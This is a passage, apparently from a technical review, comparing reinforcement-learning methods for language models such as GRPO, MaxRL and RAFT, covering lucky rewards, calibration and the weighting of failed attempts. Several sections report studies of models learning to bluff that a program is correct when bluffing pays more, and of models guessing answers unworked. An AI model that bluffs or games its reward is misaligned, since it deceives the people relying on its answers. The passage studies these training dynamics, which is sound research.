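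Luck could explain some of these gains, since a problem counts as solved if even one of thousands of final answers is correct. Majority voting, which takes the model's most frequent answer, is a stricter test because a lucky answer is rarely the most frequent. With majority voting, the larger MaxRL model scored 14.0% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems, compared with 7.0% for GRPO. On the easier MATH-500, it scored 74.0% compared with 72.4%, and on AIME 2025 it solved one more problem than GRPO. MaxRL seems to have made correct answers more dominant on some problems, but these gains are much smaller than those in pass@k.

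### Whether the logarithm is the right choice

Before MaxRL appeared, Davis and Recht wrote that, among the possible functions h(p), they "do not see a reason to prefer any h more than the identity", which corresponds to plain average success. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers. Those functions give similar results with enough data, and neither is best on every task. A sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under any of these objectives, by always answering correctly, though the choice could affect how training gets there.

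Another objection is that the logarithm is a true maximum-likelihood objective only if a prompt has a single correct response. MaxRL partly meets this objection by treating the final answer as the label and the reasoning as a hidden step. That works for a maths problem with one right answer, but it is less convincing for programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests.

A more practical argument for the logarithm is that training can permanently lose rare successes. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, point out that once good rollouts become unlikely enough, the policy rarely samples them again. A better strategy can then disappear from a finite batch. The logarithm makes this less likely by giving extra weight to the strategy's few successes.

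TailRL extends MaxRL to graded rewards by maximising the average log-probability that the reward exceeds a randomly chosen threshold. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, the policy chooses between a certain reward of 0.99 and a 1% chance of a reward of 1. Imitating the top-scoring attempts made the policy gamble every time. TailRL's objective is highest when the policy gambles about 1% of the time, which still gives it some chance of the top reward and earns 0.98 on average.

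*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) shows that the extra weight also makes training noisier. Under REINFORCE, a group with one pass in 32 produces an update about a thirty-second as long as a group in which everything passes. Under the logarithm, both updates have full length, so a single text determines the first prompt's whole contribution, even if it passed by luck. The logarithm doesn't favour lucky passes on average, but it gives each isolated lucky pass more influence.

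Zheng studies the family of weights 1/p^γ, where p is a prompt's success rate. The objective is the average success rate when γ = 0 and the average log success rate when γ = 1. The best γ depends on the measure of performance, on how easily each prompt's success rate changes, and on the noise, so there is no general reason to prefer the logarithm.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Giving hard problems more weight made updates more informative but also noisier. It worked better to give hard problems more weight early in training and medium ones more weight later. The paper's method adjusts this weighting during training, along with the balance between successes and failures. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it reached its best single-attempt accuracy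 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting.

The difference between MaxRL and GRPO may also be small in some settings. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) used MaxRL's weights to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write formally verified programs. Early runs showed no large or consistent advantage over GRPO's weights, but they were not a controlled comparison.

### When the choice of examples sets the weight

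Filtered imitation has no formula for advantages, but rules about which passes to keep have the same effect. Suppose a developer samples 100 attempts at each of three prompts. On average, the training set then contains this many examples of each:

| Rule | Prompt with 90% success | Prompt with 10% success | Prompt with 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every pass | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Keep at most four | 4 | 4 | 1 |
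| Keep at most one | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

Training on every passing sample gives prompts the same relative weights as maximizing the average success rate, at least for the first gradient step. Training on only one passing sample per prompt gives them the weights of maximizing the log success rate, truncated because some prompts never pass. A cap of four passing samples per prompt falls between the two. A developer may add a cap only to stop easy prompts from filling the training set, but it also changes which shared habits training favours across prompts.

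If the developer picks the surviving examples at random, a cap does not favour any strategy within a prompt. The passes on a prompt are independent draws from the success-conditioned policy, so a randomly chosen one follows each strategy with the same probability as before the cap. In the customer-service example, one pass drawn at random from the first batch would be a gamble 96.1% of the time, which is gambling's share of the full set. A smaller sample is noisier but has the same expected mix of strategies. Keeping the shortest pass, or the one another model scores highest, would change the mix.

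Removing duplicates does change it. Let π(s) be the probability that an attempt produces a particular correct solution s. After n attempts, s contributes one example with probability

1 − (1 − π(s))^n

If duplicates are removed, a solution s that the model produces with probability π(s) has a 1 − (1 − π(s))^n chance of entering the training set after n attempts. With 100 attempts, a solution that appears 40% of the time is almost certain to enter, and one that appears 1% of the time has a 63% chance. A fortyfold difference in how often the model produces the two solutions becomes a 1.6-fold difference in how likely they are to be trained on. When repeats are rare, the chance of entering is close to n × π(s), and removing duplicates changes little.

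The flattening makes a rare, good method less likely to disappear, but it equally helps a rare fluke, such as the botched list of divisors. In a set of passing solutions, only the relative frequencies give any information about how often each method fails, and removing duplicates discards most of that information. This is much closer to real survivorship bias than the logarithm is, because a strategy now needs only one success to count.

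More rounds of training do not fix the problem. Suppose the customer-service developer keeps one successful example of each strategy from every 1,000 conversations. After the first round, the agent asks which order the customer means in half of its conversations, up from 1%, and succeeds in 50% of conversations. Ordinary imitation needs four rounds to exceed 50%. In the developer's next batch, asking succeeds about 400 times and gambling about 100 times, but the developer again keeps one of each, so the agent stays at 50%. Ordinary imitation continues to improve towards 80%.

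Real data sets rarely contain exactly one distinct solution per strategy, so a strategy's share of the data depends on how many different passing solutions it produces, and therefore on what counts as different. Removing duplicates by exact wording would eliminate few long solutions, whereas Yuan and colleagues eliminated about nine in ten by comparing equation lists. Removing these solutions made little difference to accuracy, but they trained for only one round, too short for the loss of frequency information to build up.

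## Training tests in which the reward is partly random

In theory, a policy gradient compares strategies by their average reward, so a lucky result should count only as far as it raises that average. Two experiments tested this on language models by making the reward random. The theory held when the update subtracted a baseline from the reward and did not rescale the result. When the update also divided by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, models learned to prefer answers with a much lower average reward.

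### Forecasting random events

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 70% receives log 0.7, or −0.36, if the event happens and log 0.3, or −1.20, if it doesn't. This reward is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that stating the true probability gives the highest average score.

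If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 99% will still score better than a forecast of 70% seven times out of ten. A model would learn to exaggerate if its training counted only those wins, but would learn to forecast 70% if its training also weighed them against the losses.

The first test used synthetic data. Bereket and Leskovec randomly assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories and gave each category a hidden rate of "yes" answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then drew each question's answer once, using its category's rate as the probability of "yes". In place of a language model, they used a table with one parameter for each combination of a category and a forecast from 1% to 99%.

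In the second test, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, predicted the results of laboratory experiments. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene at a time and measured how the activity of other genes changed. The model had to give the probability that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The test questions were about genes absent from the training data.

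Bereket and Leskovec compared standard GRPO with three alternatives: GRPO without the division, PPO, and RLOO, in which the baseline for each rollout is the mean reward of the others in its group. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened:

| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
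|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the synthetic data, the model trained with standard GRPO output 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it. If the true rates are spread evenly, such forecasts are wrong by about 24 percentage points on average, which matches the table. Accuracy doesn't measure this error because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

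The other three methods did average out the luck across questions, with about 500 in each synthetic category. They could not do so within a group, because all the rollouts in a group shared the question's single recorded answer. More rollouts on the same question could not show that the answer might have been different.

The synthetic results barely changed between one and ten updates per batch, or between loose and tight limits on each update, so stale samples do not explain the overconfidence. Self-training on successes alone can also make a model overconfident, for other reasons. In the gene experiment, GRPO's validation score began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the GRPO model at the same late point as the other methods. The table therefore shows what GRPO converged to, and an earlier checkpoint might have been less overconfident.

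### Why the division causes overconfidence

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and in a group of eight rollouts four say 70% and four say 99%:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the 70% forecast | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Score of the 99% forecast | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
| Advantage of the 99% forecast, mean subtracted | +0.17 | −1.70 | −0.39 |
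| The same advantage, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

An update that only subtracts the mean preserves the sizes of wins and losses, so it makes the 99% forecast less likely. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which in this evenly split group is half the gap between the two scores, so every win becomes +1 and every loss becomes −1. Because the 99% forecast wins more often than it loses, standard GRPO reinforces it, even though its losses are about ten times as large as its wins.

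Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for groups with many different forecasts. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the part of the update from cases where the event happens by 1/σ₁, and the part from cases where it doesn't by 1/σ₀, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations of the scores within a group in the two cases. When most forecasts are above 50%, the scores differ more if the event doesn't happen, so the division reduces the penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward. Without the division, the expected advantage in a group of n is exactly (n − 1)/n times the true one, so the update has the right direction on average.

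Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend this result to events with several possible outcomes. In large groups, the divided update behaves as if the probability of outcome k were proportional to

q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

where q(k) is its true probability, σₖ is the standard deviation of the scores when k happens, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

For a yes-or-no event, this formula shows how the error compounds. If the forecasts cluster closely around some value, the update pushes them towards odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. When the true probability is 70%, the update pushes a correct forecast of 70% towards 84%, and a forecast of 84% towards 93%. The push ends only at 0% or 100%. A policy that starts with all forecasts equally likely has no such bias at first, because σ₁ and σ₀ are then equal.

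### When pass-or-fail training avoids the bias

When rewards are pass-or-fail and their random part is drawn independently for each rollout, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes only how much weight each prompt gets. This weighting produces GRPO's arcsine objective. On any one prompt, the expected update still favours the strategy that passes more often.

This depends on the reward having only two values. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a counterexample with three actions, each with a different fixed reward. In groups of two rollouts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so the expected update no longer points along the policy gradient. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a similar pattern in practice. Removing the division improved results when rewards were graded and noisy,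 but made little difference on maths problems marked right or wrong.

Pass-or-fail rewards can still cause problems if all the attempts in a group face the same random conditions. Suppose half of an agent's tasks come with severe tool faults and half with mild ones, and every attempt in a group gets the same faults. Strategy A passes 10% of the time under severe faults and 50% under mild ones. Strategy B passes 0% of the time under severe faults and 66% under mild ones, so its average pass rate is higher, at 33% compared with 30%.

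Few attempts pass under severe faults, so the rewards vary little and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies A's small lead. In large groups split evenly between the strategies, A leads by 0.46 standard deviations under severe faults and trails by 0.32 under mild ones. The update would therefore reinforce A, even though it is the worse strategy.

Sakib also used the division in the runs where all eight attempts at a task shared the same faults. Sakib proves that sharing the faults adds no bias if the update only subtracts the mean, but notes that the proof does not cover the division. The higher average success rate in those runs suggests that any bias was too small to outweigh the benefit.

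Subtracting the mean can also cause problems. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, among groups with both passes and failures, the estimated advantages are biased by an amount that depends on the prompt's difficulty. For pass-or-fail rewards, this changes how much weight a prompt gets but not which strategy gains on it, because groups where every rollout passes or every rollout fails contribute nothing to the update. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the objective itself changes if the reward for one rollout depends on the others in its group, as with a bonus for giving an unusual answer.

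### A certain payment against a gamble

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a choice between a certain reward and an uncertain one. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. Tests can't prove that it is, so answering "correct" earns b without any check. Answering "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also gives an input on which a checker confirms that the program fails. If the program has a bug that the tests miss, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for the bug is an honest attempt that earns r with probability p and otherwise nothing.

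Most of their runs used a 3-billion-parameter model and a logic puzzle with the same structure. The model reads some facts and rules and says whether a given statement follows from them. If it doesn't follow, claiming that it does is the bluff and earns 0.6. The honest attempt is to list everything that does follow, which earns r if the list is valid. On the easier version of the puzzle, 77% of the model's lists were valid before this training.

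All the runs subtracted the group mean and did not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of n rollouts with k bluffs, the expected advantages are

- bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

Every group that contains both therefore favours whichever has the higher average reward. Honesty should survive if pr/b is above 1, which for these puzzles means r above about 0.78.

Because the honest option is the gamble, the experiment also tests for survivorship bias. A successful attempt gets a higher reward than a bluff whenever r exceeds 0.6. A method that copied only the highest-reward answers would then copy only attempts, even with r well below 0.78, just as imitation led to the 1% gamble in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example.

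As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. Each honest attempt earned r with a probability of 77%, whether or not the list was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model could not raise it by writing better lists. The table shows how often the model was honest at the end of each run, on new puzzles where the statement did not follow:

| pr/b at the start | Training steps | Honest with the checker | Honest with the lottery |
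|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 100 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 160 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| 1.07 | 100 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The lottery results are the clearest evidence that these updates follow the average reward. At a ratio of 0.95, attempts earned only 5% less than a bluff on average, and about three in four won, earning 23% more than a bluff. Yet all four models almost entirely stopped making attempts. At a ratio of 1.07, attempts earned 7% more than a bluff on average, and the model kept making them even though the individual rewards were just as random.

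The lottery also rewarded thousands of invalid lists. In the runs at 1.07 and 3.00, the share of valid lists started and ended at 77%, staying between 71% and 79% throughout. The model did not make these mistakes more often, but it did not learn to avoid them either.

### How the checked reward can recover

With the checker, models sometimes stayed honest even though bluffing had the higher average reward at the start. The checker rewards only valid lists, so training raises the success rate p while honest attempts are still common. In the four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95, p rose from 77% to 86–87%, which raised the ratio to 1.06–1.07. In one of these runs, honesty fell to 6% at step 80 and recovered to 68% by step 160.

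Bottman and Oblomkov checked whether p rose only because the models had stopped attempting hard puzzles. By the end of these runs, the share of attempts that were valid was about 12 percentage points higher than the starting model's. About 11 of those points came from better answers and about 1 from attempting easier puzzles.

The outcome depends on whether training improves the attempts before the model abandons them. At a ratio of 0.80, the bluff's advantage was too large, and at most 2% of answers were honest by step 40. On a harder version of the puzzle, at a ratio of 0.92, three runs with the checker ended with 20%, 47% and 36% of answers honest, while three with the lottery ended with 0.2% or less. Before these runs finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a forecast that every lottery run would collapse and that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of ending with at least 60% of answers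 honest.

Raising p beforehand also changed the result. The researchers first trained the model on the harder puzzles, rewarding only valid answers, until its success rate rose from 66% to 77%. They then switched to the rewards that had earlier given a ratio of 0.92, and the ratio was now 1.07. Three runs starting from this model ended 78–82% honest.

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested the threshold on two code models and on a model that could decline to answer grade-school maths questions. No run that started above a ratio of 1 ended in collapse, but performance fell a long way during some of them. One code model started with a ratio of 1.25 and recognised 66% of buggy programs before training. This fell to 0% before recovering to 39% by step 100. The training set also contained correct programs, and as the model learned to call these "correct", it began to say the same of buggy ones. When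 the researchers removed the correct programs from the training set, the fall disappeared, but the model ended up calling every correct program buggy.

A habit shared by many prompts can therefore override the response that would earn the most reward on a particular prompt. In the maths experiment, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model started with an accuracy of 70%, so answering would earn an average reward of 0 at a penalty of 2.34. With a penalty four times as large, two models declined at least 99% of new questions, including every question that the starting model had answered correctly eight times out of eight.

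The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and were trained for 30 to 200 steps with rewards that the researchers chose to probe the threshold. Many settings had only one run. The gambles also succeeded often, with starting success rates between 66% and 86%. The results support the rule that training favors the strategy with the higher average reward, but they don't test what happens when successes are so rare that a batch may miss the better strategy.

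### How the division would move the threshold

Dividing by the standard deviation would make the gamble more attractive than its average reward justifies. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated this for groups of eight, using 16 sampled answers to each of 1,000 puzzles. With only the mean subtracted, the update switched from favouring bluffs to favouring attempts at a ratio of about 1. With the division, it switched at a ratio of 0.77, where r equalled b. They did not train any models with the division, so this prediction is untested.

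A group of four attempts and four bluffs shows why. Suppose r is only slightly above b and each attempt has a 77% chance of success. In 35% of such groups, all four attempts succeed, so the rewards differ only by the small gap between r and b. The division turns this gap into an advantage of +1 for each attempt and −1 for each bluff. In the other groups, failures make the attempts' average advantage negative, but never below −1. Across all groups, the attempts' average advantage is about +0.05, even though their average reward is about 23% lower than that of bluffs.

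In these puzzles, the bias would help the honest option. It arises in much the same way as the overconfident forecasts. Both the 99% forecast and the honest attempt often do slightly better than the alternative and sometimes do much worse, and the division understates the large losses.

The division works against gambles that win rarely but by a large amount, so it does not favour luck in general. A gamble that gives a reward of 10 one time in five earns twice as much on average as a certain reward of 1. But in a group of eight split evenly between the two, the divided update would make the gamble less likely.

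### Larger models and agents

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the division on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. They trained it as an agent to search a news archive and forecast real events listed on Polymarket, a prediction market. At each forecast date, the agent could see only articles available by then. All the rollouts for a question shared the same real outcome, as in the gene experiment.

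Ye and colleagues trained the agent with and without the division, using either the logarithmic score or the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, as the reward. With either reward, the division made the forecasts progressively worse by both scores, while accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the decline was in calibration, because the forecasts became too extreme. Their best agent, trained without the division, had a Brier score of 0.626 (lower is better) and an accuracy of 50.5%, compared with 0.731 and 41.6% for the starting model.

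They note that when an event has more than two outcomes, the bias does not always cause overconfidence. Depending on how much the scores vary under each outcome, it can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

*EmoCaliber* (2025) reports a similar problem in a model that recognises emotions in images and states its confidence. With standard GRPO, most of the confidence estimates rose above 90%. Removing the division and changing the reward formula at the same time fixed this, so it is unclear how much the division contributed.

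Sakib ran a test with pass-or-fail rewards that was closer to ordinary agent training. In the back-office simulation, the grader randomly marked 10% of correct results as failures. Of the groups in which all eight attempts were correct, 56% contained at least one false failure. When a group contained exactly one, standard GRPO gave that correct attempt an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35.

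Despite these errors, the trained agents succeeded in 88.0% of tests without tool faults, averaged over three runs, compared with 89.9% over two runs with an accurate grader. Each run included 19,200 attempts, so the errors had many chances to cancel out. They also affected all correct strategies equally, whereas a checker that wrongly passes a particular kind of answer raises the average reward for such answers.

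## What is lost when failed attempts are thrown away

Leaving failures out of the update does not change its expected direction, but it makes each estimate of that direction noisier, especially once successes are common. Imitating successes should therefore keep up with a policy gradient early in training and fall behind later. Two controlled comparisons found this pattern, though neither shows that noise alone causes it.

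### RAFT and GRPO on the same problems

Xiong and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on a collection of about 860,000 maths problems. In each iteration they sampled four responses to each of 1,024 prompts. RAFT trained on the passes alone. A variant, RAFT++, added importance sampling and a limit on how far each update can move the policy. GRPO and REINFORCE used all the responses. The researchers tuned each method separately and measured average accuracy on three maths benchmarks:

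| Method | Trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Passes | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Passes | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Passes and failures | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Passes and failures | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Passes and failures | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on the first model and 95% on the second. It learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it.

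The slowdown came as the policy lost *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a low-entropy policy explores too few lines of reasoning to keep improving. When they relaxed the upper limit on updates, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, the LLaMA model's entropy fell less and RAFT++ improved late in training. So at least part of what is lost by discarding failures can be recovered without using them.

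One explanation for the faster loss is that RAFT keeps training on prompts the model already solves. If all four responses pass, GRPO ignores the group, but RAFT trains on all four. Those four will seldom contain the model's different methods in their usual proportions, so training shifts the model towards whichever methods are overrepresented. If the model fitted four passes perfectly in every round, the probability that two of its answers use different methods would fall by a quarter per round on average, to about 6% of its original value after ten rounds. Real updates are much smaller, but they cause the same kind of drift, which favours neither sound methods nor lucky ones.

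Xiong and colleagues also asked why GRPO did better than REINFORCE. In tests on the LLaMA model, removing prompts on which every response failed gave REINFORCE its largest improvement. Removing prompts on which every response passed made little difference, as did dividing by the standard deviation. They concluded that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring prompts on which every response fails.

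This finding depends on how they scored failures. Their REINFORCE gave a pass +1 and a failure −1, so an all-fail group lowered the probability of every text in it. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, these groups would also have contributed nothing to the REINFORCE update. Scoring failures as −1 has the same effect as a constant baseline of one half, so failures contribute half of the expected update however rare passes are.

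One result does not fit the conclusion that harm from all-fail groups explains the difference between the two methods. Subtracting each group's mean reward also removes the all-fail groups' contribution to the update, yet this change alone did not raise the reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point. The harm is probably real, but it may not explain the whole difference.

### A grammar in which every step can be checked

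Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure whether a model reaches its answers by sound steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore compared the two approaches in an artificial language where a program can check each step. The language has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one to three strings. No two letters share a string, so every string contracts to exactly one letter. For example, if b expands to dff, dff contracts to b.

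The researchers pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions. They then gave it long words to contract, each to a single target letter. An attempt earned 1 if it had the right format and ended in the target letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the contractions obeyed the grammar.

Attempts could be at most 256 tokens long. At Difficulty 1, a solution that makes one contraction at a time fits within this limit. At Difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and each further level adds a step, so the model has to find shortcuts. A shortcut can be one of three kinds:

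- A *macro* combines successive contractions. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can go straight from bae to a.
- A *parallel* contraction makes several independent contractions at once.
- A *spurious* contraction breaks the rules of the grammar, but the attempt may still end at the target letter.

GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning used the same prompts, rewards, optimiser and penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, and both sampled four responses per prompt. Averaged over three runs, rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. GRPO kept improving and finished ahead, with its largest lead on the hardest problems.

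Before this training, the model solved 62.5% of the Difficulty 1 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, 18.75% at Difficulty 2 and 6.25% at Difficulty 3. It solved none at Difficulties 4 and 5, despite more than 16,000 attempts at each level across 16 test problems. After GRPO, it could solve problems at these two levels within 16 attempts.

GRPO still reinforced only what the policy sampled. The training problems came only from Difficulties 1 to 3, where some attempts passed, and the model reused what it learned there on longer words. Early successes under GRPO consisted mostly of single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most macros in the model's attempts were ones it had used at earlier checkpoints.

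The model trained by imitation also discovered macros and parallel contractions, but fewer than the model trained with GRPO, and it reused its macros less. It produced many more spurious contractions, which remained a large share of its shortcuts throughout training. It was therefore trying plenty of shortcuts but was poor at separating valid ones from invalid ones.

GRPO never reliably developed macros when the pretraining chains seldom contained several contractions in a row. Raising the total number of contractions without making them consecutive did not help.

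Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated part of the study with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits. They first taught it to remove one logic gate at a time, then trained it using GRPO with a 128-token limit. At four levels where the gate-by-gate solution was too long to fit, the GRPO-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts.

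All of these solutions used at least one valid macro and contained no invalid steps. In 7 of 9 cases, the model also correctly applied a simplification that training had never required, but it did not correctly apply a structurally different one in any of 11 cases. The experiment did not include a rejection-sampling run on the circuits, so it shows that GRPO can build new shortcuts in a pretrained model but not that GRPO needs failed attempts to do so.

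### The feature rule

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference in terms of *passenger actions*, which are steps that appear in a successful attempt but did not help it succeed. Imitation copies the whole attempt, including these steps. GRPO also accounts for how often the same step appears in failed attempts.

In a group of G attempts, n pass. Any given feature of an attempt, such as a particular contraction, appears in k⁺ of the passes and k⁻ of the failures.

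1. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G.
2. Each pass therefore has an advantage of √((G − n)/n), and each failure −√(n/(G − n)).
3. The total weight on attempts with the feature is k⁺√((G − n)/n) − k⁻√(n/(G − n)).
4. This equals √(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

GRPO reinforces a feature that is more frequent among the successes than among the failures, and suppresses one that is less frequent. In the divisor example, listing appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. Its total weight is −1.15, so GRPO discourages listing even though one attempt that used it succeeded.

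But imitation discourages listing as well. Six of the eight attempts used it, compared with one of the two passes, so a model that fits the passes perfectly will reduce its use from 75% to 50%. The general result follows from the definition of an average. Let f be the feature's frequency among all attempts, f⁺ its frequency among successes and f⁻ its frequency among failures. Then f = p f⁺ + (1 − p) f⁻, and rearranging gives

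f⁺ − f = (1 − p) × (f⁺ − f⁻)

The left side is the change imitation makes, and the right side is the difference in GRPO's rule times a positive number, so in expectation both methods move each feature in the same direction. Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the two methods agree when samples are unlimited and updates are tiny.

GRPO's comparison is also crude in a group of four. Suppose the only pass and one of the three failures both contain an invalid contraction. The pass has a weight of +1.73 and the failure −0.58, so GRPO makes the invalid contraction more likely. The effects would cancel only if all three failures contained it. GRPO suppresses such a step mainly through other groups, in which the failures contain it and the pass does not. Imitating the pass from one of those groups would also make the step less likely.

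The gap between the methods must therefore come from finite samples and repeated fitting. A single small update on a successful attempt with an incidental feature does little harm, and later groups of attempts can reverse it. Repeated updates on the same few successes push the feature's probability towards its frequency in those successes, which is 100% if a prompt has only one. The timing of the plateau also fits the noise explanation, since failures reduce the update's noise more as the success rate rises.

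The different weighting of hard prompts explains little here. With groups of four, GRPO weights a small rise in the success rate by about 1.6 at p = 0.5 and 1.7 near zero, so it treats hard and easy prompts almost alike. In the strictly on-policy runs in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, training on successes alone matched GRPO, which supports the finite-sample account. However, the grammar runs all used groups of four, so they cannot show how much of the gap larger samples would close.

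Some spurious contractions may also contribute to success rather than being passengers. The reward does not depend on whether a contraction is valid, so an invalid one may be the step that reached the target letter. If such a step raised the success rate, both methods would reinforce it.

### Wrong steps in correct solutions

Imitating unhelpful steps in correct solutions had already caused trouble in ordinary maths training. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. They kept the number of questions fixed and increased the number of solutions from 10,000 to 50,000. Test accuracy levelled off, and on grade-school problems it eventually fell.

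Researchers suspected that solutions with correct final answers can contain wrong or irrelevant steps that harm training, which a check of the final answer misses. To test this, they collected steps after which the model usually went on to a wrong answer, and inserted them into correct solutions. Every solution still ended with the correct answer, but the model trained on them did worse than the model that had written the original solutions, and it often produced more of these bad steps.

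The remedy was to judge each step separately, by the change in the chance of success:

advantage of step i = success rate of continuations after step i − success rate before it

A step that barely changes the chance of success has an advantage near zero, and a step that lowers it has a negative advantage. Setlur and colleagues estimated these success rates by sampling new continuations from points along failed solutions. They then cut off each failed solution at its worst step and trained the model to prefer a correct solution to the truncated one, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs.

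In this setting, training on failed attempts worked as well as having eight times as much data once the researchers had located the mistake in each one. Copying the model's own successes worked only as well as having twice as much data. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole failed ones, without locating the mistake, gave no improvement over the starting model.

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes a similar test on two reasoning models with 30 billion parameters. When the models resumed a correct attempt from 90% of the way through, they sometimes reached a wrong answer, especially if the attempt was short. In those cases, the original success was partly a guess. Many failed attempts had been on the right path. A single score for a whole answer therefore rewards bad steps in correct attempts and penalizes good steps in failed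 ones.

### Training on failures alone

Other researchers separated the effects of the two kinds of attempt by training on one kind at a time. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 7,500 problems and eight attempts per problem. They also tried a mixture in which passes had a tenth of the weight of failures:

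| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Passes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Failures, with passes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on successful attempts made the model better at solving a problem on its first attempt. But given 256 attempts, it solved fewer MATH problems than it had before this training. Rare ways of solving some problems had become rarer, which is consistent with the loss of entropy in RAFT++. The AIME results are less informative because each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

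Training on failures alone improves accuracy because penalizing a token shifts its probability to the others in proportion to how likely they already are. If the model's other likely choices are good, the answer improves. Zhu and colleagues add that the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, whereas training on successes keeps making already correct answers more likely. Their method depends on the model already knowing a good deal, and accuracy declined after hundreds of steps on failures alone.

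*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three starting models and found that training needed both passed and failed attempts. Trained on passes alone, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out. Its reward fell sharply before recovering, which suggests that guessing became more common before it raised the reward. An exact policy gradient with small steps would not have lowered the reward. Trained on failures alone, the same model's output became garbled. In separate tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, validation results were best when passes had half the usual weight relative to failures.

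Failures made a larger difference in an experiment from *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 20 attempts at each of 50 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained only on tokens where the model had been uncertain. Training on the successful attempts raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 29.8% to 39.8%. Adding the failures raised it to 50.2%, about the same as full reinforcement learning.

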